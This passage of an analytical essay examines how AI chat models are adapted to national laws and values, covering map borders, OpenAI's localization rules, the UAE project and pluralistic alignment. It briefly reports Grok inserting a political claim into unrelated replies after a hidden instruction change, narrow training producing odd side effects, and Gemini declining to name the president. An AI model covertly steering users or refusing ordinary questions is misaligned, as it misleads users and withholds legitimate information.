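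Other laws reach further. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and the Digital Services Act covers services offered to people in the EU. In 2000 Germany's highest criminal court held that German law applied to Frederick Töben, who had denied the Holocaust on a website run from Australia, because people in Germany could read the site. German courts later took a narrower view of jurisdiction. India's Information Technology Act covers offences committed abroad if they involve a computer in India. On paper, Hong Kong's national security law applies to anyone in the world who incites the separation of any part of China. A company with no staff or sales in a country can ignore much of this, but large developers usually have both.

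In three decisions from 2019, judges reached different conclusions about whether a company must remove content worldwide or only for local users.

*Google v CNIL* concerned the right to have old personal information left out of search results. CNIL, France's privacy regulator, had fined Google €100,000 for removing links only from its European sites. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law does not require worldwide removal, since many countries either don't recognise this right or balance it differently against the public's interest in information. Google still had to remove the links across the EU and seriously discourage users there from reaching them through its other sites. But the Court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved. France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2020.

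Nine days after that ruling, the same Court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*. A Facebook user had called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, a "corrupt oaf" and a traitor. The Court held that EU law did not stop an Austrian court from ordering Facebook to remove the post worldwide, within the limits of international law. The order could cover reposts with essentially the same meaning, as long as Facebook didn't have to assess each one for itself. The Digital Services Act has since required authorities to limit the territorial scope of removal orders to what is strictly necessary.

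The Delhi High Court went furthest, in a case brought by Ramdev, a yoga teacher and businessman. He wanted videos removed that were based on a book about him, which an Indian court had already restricted. Facebook, Google and Twitter offered to block the videos for users in India. Justice Prathiba Singh ordered the companies to remove videos uploaded from India worldwide, but to block those uploaded abroad only in India. She reasoned that a person who uploads a video in India puts it on a global network from there, so the remedy should cover the network. Facebook appealed. In 2021 another judge of the court ordered search engines to remove a woman's photographs from results worldwide, after a pornographic website took them from her social media accounts.

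Justice Singh's test is hard to apply to a chat model. If a user in Delhi types a question and a computer in Oregon generates the reply, it isn't obvious that anyone has uploaded anything from India. If the user then posts the reply on Facebook, the upload plainly happened in India. The Austrian approach has a different weakness. A model rarely writes the same sentence twice, so finding every reply "with essentially the same meaning" would require the kind of judgment that the Court said Facebook need not exercise.

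All three cases were about harm to a named person. A court that extended their reasoning to borders would let one country control what the rest of the world reads about its dispute with a neighbour. If India ordered the worldwide removal of every map with China's line, and China did the same for India's, nobody could publish either. The sensible default is to limit each order to users in the country that made it, as map companies did long before chat models existed.

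### Maps that change with the viewer

In a policy post, Google (2009) said that for disputed places it considered authoritative references such as the UN, local users' expectations, and local law. It admitted that these could conflict, for instance where laws "prohibit acknowledging regional conflicts". Google already ran Maps on 32 national domains, and one reader asked in a comment under the post why the Chinese version showed Arunachal Pradesh in China.

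By 2014, Google Maps showed three versions of that border. *See how borders change on Google Maps depending on where you are* (Yanofsky, 2014) reports that Indian viewers saw the state as part of India, Chinese viewers saw it as part of China, and American viewers saw it as separate from both. Google told Yanofsky that it followed local regulations where it had local versions.

In *MapWatch*, Soeller, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) checked this more systematically. Every week, they downloaded Google's and Bing's world maps as they would appear in 250 countries and territories, and paid online workers to look for borders that had changed. They found seven places where the border depended on the viewer's country. Viewers in Russia saw a solid border around Crimea, viewers in Ukraine saw none, and everyone else saw a dashed line. On Google's version for mainland China, the country's territory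 took up about 21% more pixels than on the versions for other places, mostly because of China's claim line in the South China Sea.

Legal compulsion doesn't explain all of this. Google had largely withdrawn from mainland China in 2010 but still drew a map to suit the Chinese government. Microsoft, which did a lot of business there, didn't change the South China Sea on Bing. Soeller and colleagues noticed that five of the seven cases involved economically powerful countries such as China, India and Russia. They suspected that market size gave those governments leverage, but seven cases are too few to be sure.

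Users got no notice that other versions existed. Google's help page *Understand country borders and names* still explains dashed lines without mentioning that they can depend on the viewer's country. In November 2025, press reports suggested that Google had just removed the border of Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco largely controls and an independence movement claims. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Google denies removing W.Sahara border for Morocco users* (2025), Google replied that people in Morocco had never seen the border on its maps. This seems to conflict with MapWatch, which described Bing, but not Google, as hiding the line from Moroccans in 2015. Either Google or MapWatch may be mistaken, and outsiders can't easily tell which without a public archive of old maps.

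Some companies now openly sell a choice of national views. HERE's guide for programmers, *Apply custom geopolitical views*, shows a map with dashed lines in Kashmir by default and a single line of code that switches it to India's or Pakistan's view. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025) found that search results about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict also differed significantly by location when automated users in Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Brazil queried three search engines.

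### When a chat model copies the maps

A developer could apply the same method to chat by detecting the user's country and adding an instruction about borders. For a map drawn for a user in Delhi or Shanghai, this may be the only lawful option besides refusing, but it works less well for conversation.

Scale is one difficulty. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), which introduced the BorderLines dataset, counted 251 disputed territories with 580 claims. A map company can draw each claimant's version once, but a chat model may have to deal with Arunachal Pradesh in a travel plan, a translation, a school quiz or a short story, and a rule written for maps won't reliably cover all of these uses.

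Travel makes "the user's country" ambiguous. Roaming phones often connect through their home network, and office networks and VPNs can make a user appear to be on another continent. Soeller and colleagues had contacts in mainland China who saw the Hong Kong version of Google Maps because their internet provider was based in Hong Kong. An online map can update when the user changes country, but a chat history keeps the old answer, so someone who asked about Aksai Chin in London can reread that answer in Delhi and then get a different one in the same chat. Chinese regulations also forbid carrying a nonconforming map into or out of the country, a rule that is harder to interpret for digital maps than for paper ones.

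For people living abroad, location and language can point to different countries. If the developer sets rules by location, an Indian student in Toronto who asks in Hindi gets Canada's rules, plus whatever slant the model learned from Hindi text. If the developer goes by language instead, a Canadian learning Hindi gets India's rules. Location-based rules also apply to people who reject the account of the government they live under. For example, a supporter of independence for Western Sahara who lives in Casablanca sees the Moroccan map.

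When someone shares a link to an online map, the recipient can open it and see their own country's version, but a screenshot of a chat reply stays the same wherever it is sent. An answer that followed Indian law in Mumbai may be unlawful when someone posts it in Shanghai, where the regulations forbid individuals as well as companies to post nonconforming maps. Two screenshots seen side by side can also make the developer look dishonest to both countries, because it would be telling each what its government wants to hear and neither screenshot would explain why.

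The method fails completely once people run a model on their own machines. A downloaded model has no dependable way to detect its location, and the developer can't add an instruction when a law changes. The developer could ship a file of country rules with the model, but the user could edit or delete it. Users in Delhi, Shanghai and Berlin all get the same training about the Himalayas, and if the model can draw a map with borders, that map will violate at least one of the two map laws.

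## How do developers adapt a model to a country?

Google could show each country its own map because it could change a border without changing anything else. A chat model has no separate part for history or religion, so a developer that wants different answers in different countries has to decide how deeply to change the model. Deeper changes generally cost more and take longer to undo.

Abu Musa, for example, is a small island that Iran controls and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) claims. It lies in waters that Iran calls the Persian Gulf and Emirati officials call the Arabian Gulf. If the Emirati government wanted a model to treat the island as Emirati, the developer could do this in five ways.

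| Method | What the developer would do | Cost | What the user sees | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | Add a line telling the model that the island is Emirati | Minutes of work | Usually nothing | Delete the line |
| Country-specific retrieval | Make the model search approved Emirati sites first | Licences and a search index to maintain | Perhaps links, but not the sites it skipped | Change the list of sites |
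| Output filter | Block replies that call the island Iranian | Word lists or classifiers in every language, with constant upkeep | A stock refusal, or nothing if the filter swaps the wording | Switch it off |
| Further training | Train the model on many replies that give the Emirati account | People to write and rate examples, again for each new model | Nothing | Return to an earlier copy |
| Separate model | Build a new model on text chosen for the UAE | Millions of dollars, and far more for a leading model | The model's name | Replace the whole model |

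### What each method can change by accident

An instruction about one subject can affect answers about others. In May 2025 Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that the country's government rejects, in replies to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions, which users could not see. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

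Businesses that build on a model can add instructions too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a business that has the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI generally allows this and acknowledges that the person asking may not know about it.

Retrieval gives the model whatever is on the chosen pages, including mistakes and the publisher's style rules on disputed names. In January 2025 the French developer Mistral made a deal with the news agency Agence France-Presse to let its chatbot use the agency's stories. Such a deal can make answers about recent news more reliable, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training. If someone asks for a short story set on Abu Musa, the model may not search, and the story could again treat the island as Iranian.

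Filters tend to block too much. In 2024 Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer, in India and elsewhere, and a year later Gemini still sometimes declined to name the sitting American president. But developers can easily vary filters by country. In January 2026 X announced that it would block Grok from making images of real people in revealing clothes wherever such images are illegal. Filtering replies about Abu Musa would be harder, because the filter would have to distinguish a reply that calls the island Iranian from one that quotes Iran's foreign minister doing so.

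OpenAI tunes ChatGPT for a local market by training it further, according to Albergotti's (2026) Semafor report, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. Building a model from scratch would cost too much, so the company adds new layers to the finished one. For a dialect, small adjustments can be enough because they help the model make better use of samples of that dialect in its original training text.

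This method can have strange side effects. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, training on Chinese state media also changed a model's answers in Japanese. In December 2025, researchers including Jan Betley and Owain Evans reported that they had trained a model to use the old German names of cities that are now in countries such as Poland. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions as though it were in Germany between the 1910s and the 1940s. Training a model to use a government's official place names could therefore have side effects, even though the government might think the request harmless. The researchers trained on a very narrow set of examples, though, and a developer that mixed the names with ordinary text and tested the result would probably see a smaller effect.

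Developers who build a separate model choose everything, but they may not have enough local text. They often fill the gap with English or translated pages, which contain foreign accounts of history. This may have happened with the Russian model GigaChat-Max. The UAE already has its own Arabic model, Jais 3, from an Abu Dhabi university and the company Inception42 (Arafa, 2026, *Talking your language*).

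### OpenAI's localization policy

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offered governments help with data centres and a "customized ChatGPT" for their citizens, localized for their language and culture (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published on 6 February, sets limits on that customization. OpenAI says it localizes ChatGPT because few countries can develop leading models themselves, and governments have told it they want more than a translation.

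In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, a reply's wording and tone may vary by country, but the substance and balance of its facts must stay the same. If the law requires an omission, OpenAI must tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI must also identify anything added, whereas Google Maps gave no such notice.

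OpenAI has rules, which it calls red lines, that apply to every deployment, including those for governments. It will not allow its models to enable violence, persecution or mass surveillance. It also won't let anyone use them to manipulate people, exclude them on a large scale or erode their participation in civic life, and it commits to protecting users' privacy. These rules should stop a government from using a model to hunt for dissidents, but they don't clearly rule out a one-sided account of a disputed border.

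The promise about facts depends on the objectivity rule in OpenAI's Model Spec. Under the October 2025 edition, the model should answer factual questions from reliable evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, it should usually give context without taking a stance, but it should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. When a subject has several significant views, the model should give the strongest arguments for each and allocate space according to their "level of acceptance and evidential support".

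That phrase combines two of the six meanings of neutrality, weight by opinion and weight by evidence. In the invented country, where most residents disagree with most specialists, the two lead to opposing answers. OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, so two of its employees could follow the same rule and produce quite different answers.

One of the examples in OpenAI's Model Spec shows how much the setting matters. A user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, and the approved reply is a warm yes. OpenAI marks it as a violation to add critical remarks about the nation's treatment of marginalised communities, because this implies there is one correct way to celebrate. That seems right for someone who only wants reassurance. But in some countries one community celebrates the national day while another mourns it, and those who mourn could reasonably feel that the warm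 yes leaves them out.

### Rules that localization can override

OpenAI ranks its rules by how easily someone can override them. Users and outside businesses can't override the top rules, and they can override the objectivity rule only with an explicit instruction. Hints in the conversation can override the lowest rules, called guidelines. OpenAI promises that localization will never override any rule above the guidelines, except to comply with the law.

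The objectivity rule is therefore protected, but the rule "No topic is off limits", which also matters for national disputes, is not. This second rule forbids the model from avoiding a subject merely because it is sensitive. OpenAI reasons that refusing to discuss a polarising event implicitly endorses the status quo. In its example, a user asks about Tiananmen Square, and the model breaks the rule if it refuses to answer or if it describes the square's cultural heritage but omits the killings in 1989.

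Since this rule is only a guideline, a localized ChatGPT could avoid a sensitive subject without breaking the promise as written. A separate rule might prevent that, because it treats refusing to engage with controversial topics as a way of steering users. But that rule forbids the model from pursuing an agenda "of its own", and a government's agenda isn't obviously the model's own.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) also commits the company to never using its own standing instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. OpenAI can't give the same guarantee about training, which can unintentionally teach a model behaviour that contradicts the Model Spec's rules. The company treats such cases as serious bugs and acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

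OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new edition on 29 October 2026, organised around five values that include honesty and avoiding harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it similar to the previous edition in philosophy and practice, and found the red-line principles unchanged. The October 2025 edition put the limits on localization under the red-line principles heading.

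### Estonian schools and the Emirati government

OpenAI's promise about facts may not cover its two best-known country projects, because the company makes that promise for consumer products. It encourages businesses that build on its models, and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts, to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to.

In Estonia, OpenAI is piloting a localized ChatGPT for students that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. Estonia's national AI Leap programme set out to bring AI tools to about 20,000 upper-secondary students in its first year. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, so it appears to run through an organisation's account. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the pilot in one sentence and doesn't explain which of the five methods it uses or how the localized ChatGPT treats history.

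Following a curriculum should cause little trouble in maths or biology. In history, Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while Russia's government maintains that Estonia joined lawfully. Many Estonian students speak Russian at home and may hear both accounts. A tutor that followed the curriculum closely could get every fact right and still change the balance by spending far more time on the events the curriculum emphasises. Schools may want this, since a curriculum is largely a set of choices about emphasis. Anyone with access to both the Estonian and global versions of ChatGPT could check for a difference by asking them the same questions about 1940.

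Semafor describes a more political kind of localization in the UAE. In February 2026 Albergotti reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told him that the UAE government would use it. One person who had worked on the project told him that the UAE hoped the chatbot's political line would be consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser, so OpenAI's partner is hardly independent of its customer. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, had also bought shares in OpenAI.

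OpenAI planned to keep offering the UAE's public a different product, the global ChatGPT, which would work much as it does elsewhere except where Emirati law prohibits certain content. In those cases, it planned to tell users that a restriction applied. A civil servant who asks about Abu Musa at work and again on a phone at home might get two different answers. OpenAI's promise about facts would clearly cover the answer at home but might not cover the one at work.

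A government has ordinary reasons to want such a tool. Diplomats need drafts that use official names and positions, as a human speechwriter would. The risk is greater if officials use the tool to find out what happened, or if the government later puts it on public websites or in schools. OpenAI had launched its country programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", but the UAE is a federation of monarchies with no political parties. OpenAI can fairly answer that residents keep access to the global version.

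Albergotti expects governments to find AI models much harder to control than social media. Models' answers are somewhat unpredictable, users can sometimes bypass a model's restrictions through prompting, and people can run small open models on their phones.

Since then, the UAE and OpenAI have signed more agreements. These followed a meeting on 2 November between Abu Dhabi's crown prince and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* lists four, covering government services, energy, investment and education. Abu Dhabi also launched a plan for machine-readable government. Its first pilot uses AI to help check applications to import food, and officials still make the final decisions.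 G42 remains involved as a party to the energy agreement, according to Gnana's *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (2026).

According to *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), a senior Abu Dhabi official said the partnership began early in the year, at about the time of the Semafor report. The government work could include the version that Albergotti described, but tasks such as checking food imports don't require a model with a political outlook. The claim that the UAE hoped for a version that follows the monarchy's political line still rests on one unnamed person's account, and nobody has shown that a finished product does so.

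### Other developers' written rules

OpenAI seems unusual in having a public policy on localization. Anthropic, Google, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek have apparently published nothing equivalent, though several have written rules on contested topics.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Where the evidence is clear, it should state the facts plainly even if some people won't like them. Businesses can change many defaults, but Claude must always tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why. OpenAI's notices tell users more because they have to give a reason. But Anthropic's rule also covers products that other companies build, while OpenAI only encourages such openness in those products.

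Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a model follows a specific rule, for example by looking for the required notice in its replies. Good judgment may work better in a dispute that no rule covers, but it is harder to tell whether a model has used it.

In its overview of its approach to the Gemini app, Google says Gemini should give a range of views when a user asks for an opinion without offering one. Google also publishes figures on government requests to remove content from its products. Neither source shows whether Gemini describes Kashmir differently in Srinagar than in London.

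xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions after the South African episode. Versions from 2025 told the model to look for sources representing all sides, to assume that opinions in the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. Because xAI publishes the instructions themselves, a critic can check whether a line in them might explain a particular reply. Anthropic does the same for its own apps. But the instructions don't reveal anything about how the developer trained the model.

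Mistral has usage rules and technical documentation, but apparently no public statement on how its models should treat disputed history. It helps customers train its models further, which leaves many decisions about disputed history to the customer. In 2025 it released Saba, a model trained on text from the Middle East and South Asia.

The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have avoided the hardest case, mainland China, by not offering their chat models to the public there. As a result, they haven't had to explain how those models would meet the Chinese standard's refusal tests.

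DeepSeek must meet China's requirements at home. It publishes terms of use and technical reports, but apparently no guide to how its models should answer questions on contested subjects. Users in China can at least read the Interim Measures and the national standard to learn what the state expects. A school in Nairobi that downloads a DeepSeek model has no comparable document listing the restrictions that came with it.

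## Whose values would a localized model carry?

Before a developer can adapt a model to a country, somebody has to decide which views represent that country. Advocates of localization make a serious case for local models, but they tend to say less about this decision.

### The case for localization

Part of the case rests on self-government. Voters can remove a minister who rewrites the schoolbooks, but they have no say over who runs a company in San Francisco, even if its model answers more of their children's history questions than the schoolbooks do. In Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, warns against this kind of dependence. A government paper, the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), makes a milder call for AI "aligned with national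 priorities".

Models also learn much of their values from English text, and those values fit some countries badly. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's models with surveys from 107 countries and territories. All the models' values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and were furthest from those of places such as Jordan and Libya.

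A model needs to do more than translate to serve people in their own terms. A Carnegie Endowment study of Southeast Asian models, finished in December 2024, gives an example from Bali, where writers recognise degrees of truth instead of separating history from fiction as Western writers do. The degree depends on how sacred a text's form and language are. A model that calls one of these texts a "legend" makes a judgment that many Balinese readers wouldn't. The Malay word for sovereignty, *kedaulatan*, likewise comes from a root that describes a ruler's mystical authority, not a bounded territory.

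Indian advocates make similar points. When the government chose Sarvam to build a national model, Raghavan promised citizens AI that "feels familiar, not foreign". Ramakrishnan, in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine Shaastra, wants models to reflect "India's own philosophical traditions and social realities" rather than a translation of someone else's.

Raghavan has a product to sell, but that doesn't make him wrong. A foreign developer has little standing to settle these matters alone, but it is much less clear who inside the country should. India's philosophical traditions, for example, include both polytheistic and atheistic ones.

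### Five candidates and one question

A religious dispute in Malaysia shows how much the choice of values matters. Malay-speaking Christians, most of whom live in Sabah and Sarawak on Borneo, call God "Allah". Many of the country's Muslims believe the word belongs to Islam and that Christians who use it may confuse or convert Muslims. About 63% of Malaysians are Muslim and 9% are Christian. A user might ask a model whether Christians in Malaysia may call God "Allah".

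| Who speaks for Malaysia | Likely answer | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Yes in Borneo, no elsewhere | The home ministry banned the word in Christian publications in 1986; a later government stopped defending the ban in 2023 |
| Courts | Broadly yes | The High Court struck down the ban in 2021, but in 2013 an appeal court had ruled against a Catholic newspaper |
| Majority | Probably no | In Sarawak, where about half of residents are Christian, probably yes |
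| Experts | It depends on the field | Historians can point to a Malay gospel printed in 1629 that uses the word; the National Fatwa Council, a body of Islamic scholars, reserves it for Muslims |
| Minority | Yes | Christians who pray in English, Chinese or Tamil have less at stake |

A model that followed the government or the courts would have had to change its answer within the past few years. A developer that deferred to experts would still have to choose between historians and religious scholars.

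As with Ayodhya, some of the conflict goes away if the model separates questions of fact, law and values. Malay-speaking Christians have used the word "Allah" for about four centuries, and public opinion can't change that. Whether they may lawfully use it depends on the state, because several states on the peninsula restrict it. Only whether they *should* use it is a question of values, on which the majority and the minority disagree. A developer who promises to give the model "Malaysian values" hasn't said how it would answer that question.

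### What three kinds of pluralism do to a 10% minority

A developer could try to represent the disagreement instead of choosing a side. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) sets out three ways to do this, which differ greatly in how they treat a minority.

In *Overton pluralism*, the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Sorensen and colleagues suggest developers could survey people and set a minimum level of support.

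A view held by 10% of people would appear in every reply if the minimum support for inclusion were 5%, and in none if it were 15%. Malaysia's Christians alone would fall just short of a 10% minimum in a national survey, but would exceed it in a survey of Sarawak. A minimum also doesn't determine how much room each included view gets, so false balance is still a risk. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models were bad at this.

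*Steerable pluralism* means a model can faithfully adopt a chosen perspective, such as a religion, a school of philosophy or a nationality. The effect on the 10% minority depends on who chooses. If users choose, members of the minority can get their own view in full but may never encounter anyone else's. If a government chooses for everyone, as it might with the Emirati version of ChatGPT, the minority's view can disappear from the model's answers. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad labels hide differences among the people they describe.

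Under *distributional pluralism*, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. A view held by about a tenth of that population would appear in about one reply in ten. Someone who asked once would have a 90% chance of missing it, and someone who asked five times would still have a 59% chance. This makes sense for a researcher simulating a survey, but it is odd for anyone else because two neighbours could get opposite answers by chance. It also reproduces common but harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

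A model can match national figures and still be wrong about a minority. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and all of its members would answer "yes" to a question, as would 20% of everyone else. Nationally, 28% of people would answer "yes". A model that answers "yes" 28% of the time, whoever is asking, matches the national figure exactly, but it gives members of the minority their community's answer only 28% of the time.

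Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a related example in which people split 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only a tenth of the total, which looks like a good score, but it leaves out the view held by one person in ten. Wu and Bodhwani argue that researchers should report such omissions separately.

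Surveys also measure a minority's opinions less precisely than a country's. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. It will include only about 100 members of a 10% minority, so the margin for their opinions is about 10 points.

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralism and related subjects, up to October 2026. Of these, 29 clearly stated both a form of pluralism and whose opinions they measured it against. None of the 29 tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or minority. A developer would need to know something close to this before claiming that a model represents Malaysian views on the word "Allah".

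### Measuring a nation in a model

Most researchers have instead compared a model's answers with national surveys. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this kind, GlobalOpinionQA, from 2,556 multiple-choice survey questions. For each question, they compared the probability an Anthropic model gave each option with the share of people in a country who had chosen it. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make its answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages.

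The researchers then asked the model how someone from a named country would respond. Its answers generally moved closer to that country's, but sometimes they relied on a stereotype. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, about the same share as Americans. When asked to answer for a Russian, the model chose that option 73.9% of the time and cited Orthodox Christianity and traditional family values. It gave "morally acceptable" a 0.5% chance, although 42.1% of Russians had chosen it.

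Tao and colleagues tried a similar remedy, which they call cultural prompting. They told the model to answer ten survey questions as an average person born and living in a particular country, then placed its answers on a standard two-dimensional map of national values. In a later version of the study that included GPT-4o, the instruction moved that model's answers closer to the named country's position for 71% of countries and territories. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But its distance from Finland, which it had matched almost perfectly by default, rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

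All of those models are out of date. In 2025 Yong Cao and colleagues tried training models on survey results to teach them how opinion is spread, not just which answer is most common. This kind of training can fail too. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found that some models simulating survey respondents kept 70% to 87% of the real spread of opinion in rich Western democracies, but only 11% to 60% elsewhere. A smaller family of models showed little difference. Where the effect occurs, it makes non-Western countries look more unanimous than they are, which is bad for their minorities.

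Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured whether models exaggerate the differences *between* countries. They tested four fairly small models on surveys of values and personality. When they told a model only which country its imaginary respondent came from, the differences between countries were 184% to 501% of their real size. Giving each respondent a detailed profile, with traits drawn at random from a fixed list, shrank the differences to between 14% and 59% of their real size. The detailed profiles mostly scored better on the usual measures of accuracy, so a developer relying on those measures might not notice that the simulated respondents from Kenya and Germany were too similar.

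Wording also affects newer models' answers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 survey questions in four ways. The table shows how far GPT-5.4's answers were from those of real respondents, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the maximum distance). The last column compares each result with its answers to the plain question in English.

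| What the prompt added | Distance from real answers | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but in the local language | 0.341 | −0.005 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.336 | 0.007 |
| Answer as if you are from the country | 0.313 | 0.031 |
| How would someone from the country answer? | 0.270 | 0.073 |

Asking the models for a prediction reduced the error by about a fifth, while mentioning the user's nationality reduced it by about 2%. Asking for a prediction helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 most and made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models improved most on religion and did badly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for example, considerably overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions, an error that an Indian government might have little reason to correct.

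This is a reason for developers to have a model *report* what people in a country think rather than adopt their supposed opinions. "Most Malaysians probably disagree" leaves room for the minority, and anyone can check it against a poll, whereas a model that answers as "a Malaysian" has to pick one opinion. These surveys mostly cover values, though, and a model that predicts how religious Indians are may still misstate what they believe about a particular temple.

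### Sovereign models

Governments have paid for several sovereign models, which are built or adapted under national programmes. The values in these models don't always come from the country that funded them, even though sovereign models ought to be the most likely to carry local values.

AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, released the first version of SEA-LION in December 2023 to serve Southeast Asia. That month Singapore's government committed 70 million Singapore dollars (about US$50 million) to a wider programme that includes the model. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Southeast Asian languages made up 13% of the model's training text. Their share in Meta's Llama 2 was 0.5% or less. English still made up 64% of SEA-LION's training text. Later versions start from finished models by companies such as Google and Alibaba, so they inherit some of those developers' choices.

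Local text has its own slant. The Carnegie Endowment points out that people mostly write Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, on social media and seldom in official documents, so a model trained on it may pick up an anti-establishment bias. A model trained on ministry websites would probably pick up the opposite bias, though that text is just as authentically Singaporean.

SEA-LION also weakens the argument from self-government. It works in Malay, Thai and Vietnamese, among other languages, but only Singapore's voters can hold its funders to account. A Malaysian who objects to an American company's answer about the word "Allah" has nearly as much reason to object to an answer from an agency in Singapore.

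In early 2024, the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported an informal comparison of how AI models described Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for three decades. GPT-4 and Llama 2 mentioned his human rights record, while SEA-LION focused mainly on his achievements. One question to an early version of SEA-LION is limited evidence, but it suggests that a localized model's answers can favor those who held power.

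India's best-known sovereign models come from Sarvam and BharatGen. *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models* (Madgula, 2026) lists both among the developers that unveiled models in February. BharatGen is a government-funded group of universities and research institutes led by IIT Bombay. Sarvam is a private company, but it trained its February models on computing power that the government provided. *Can Sarvam justify its $53 mn backing and govt mandate* (Agarwal, 2025) reported that it had raised $53 million from investors including Lightspeed and Peak XV.

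ThePrint's opinion piece *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (2026) argues that sovereignty comes in layers and that the model is the easiest layer to build. Sarvam built an earlier model, Sarvam-M, on one from the French company Mistral, which supports some of this argument.

In November 2026 Sarvam also opened Token Factory, a service that gives businesses access to several companies' models on computers in India. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) reports criticism of Sarvam for including Chinese models. According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), the government denied that Sarvam had misused public support, and Sarvam replied that the service runs on privately funded chips. Both responses concern funding. Running DeepSeek's model in Bengaluru keeps an Indian company's data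 in India but leaves the model's built-in restrictions in place.

Researchers have published far more about the politics of Chinese models than about how Sarvam's and BharatGen's models handle disputed history. The nearest evidence comes from other Indian models. Bose (2025), in *Everyone's asking DeepSeek tough questions. Spare a thought for Indian Krutrim AI*, found that Krutrim, a chatbot built by the Indian company Ola, gave answers about as evasive as DeepSeek's on sensitive subjects, possibly just because Ola wanted to avoid trouble.

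Wedgwood and colleagues included three smaller local models in their survey test. One was Airavata, a Hindi model from AI4Bharat, the IIT Madras group that works with Sarvam. When asked to predict Indians' answers in Hindi, it improved on the baseline by 0.031, compared with 0.093 for GPT-5.4 and 0.108 for Gemini. Jais-2-8B, an Arabic model from the UAE, did slightly worse than the baseline on Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. These models are much smaller than the American models, so the comparison tests size as much as origin. Still, local training alone didn't make them better at predicting local opinion.

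The state of Maharashtra is now giving about 2,500 of its officials access to Indus, an assistant from Sarvam, for tasks such as researching policy and drafting replies. The state once banned James Laine's book on Shivaji, and in 2010 India's Supreme Court upheld a ruling overturning the ban. If an official asks Indus to draft a letter about the book, Sarvam can't settle the wording by making the model more Indian, because the state government and the court are both Indian and disagreed about the ban.

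## Is one global standard any less partial?

A developer could apply the same rules in every country to avoid choosing between a state government and a court. Somebody still has to write those rules, and a company's own staff are a poor choice if the aim is fairness to people in other countries. The main alternative is international human rights law, which governments negotiated at the United Nations and most have accepted.

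### What Article 19 allows

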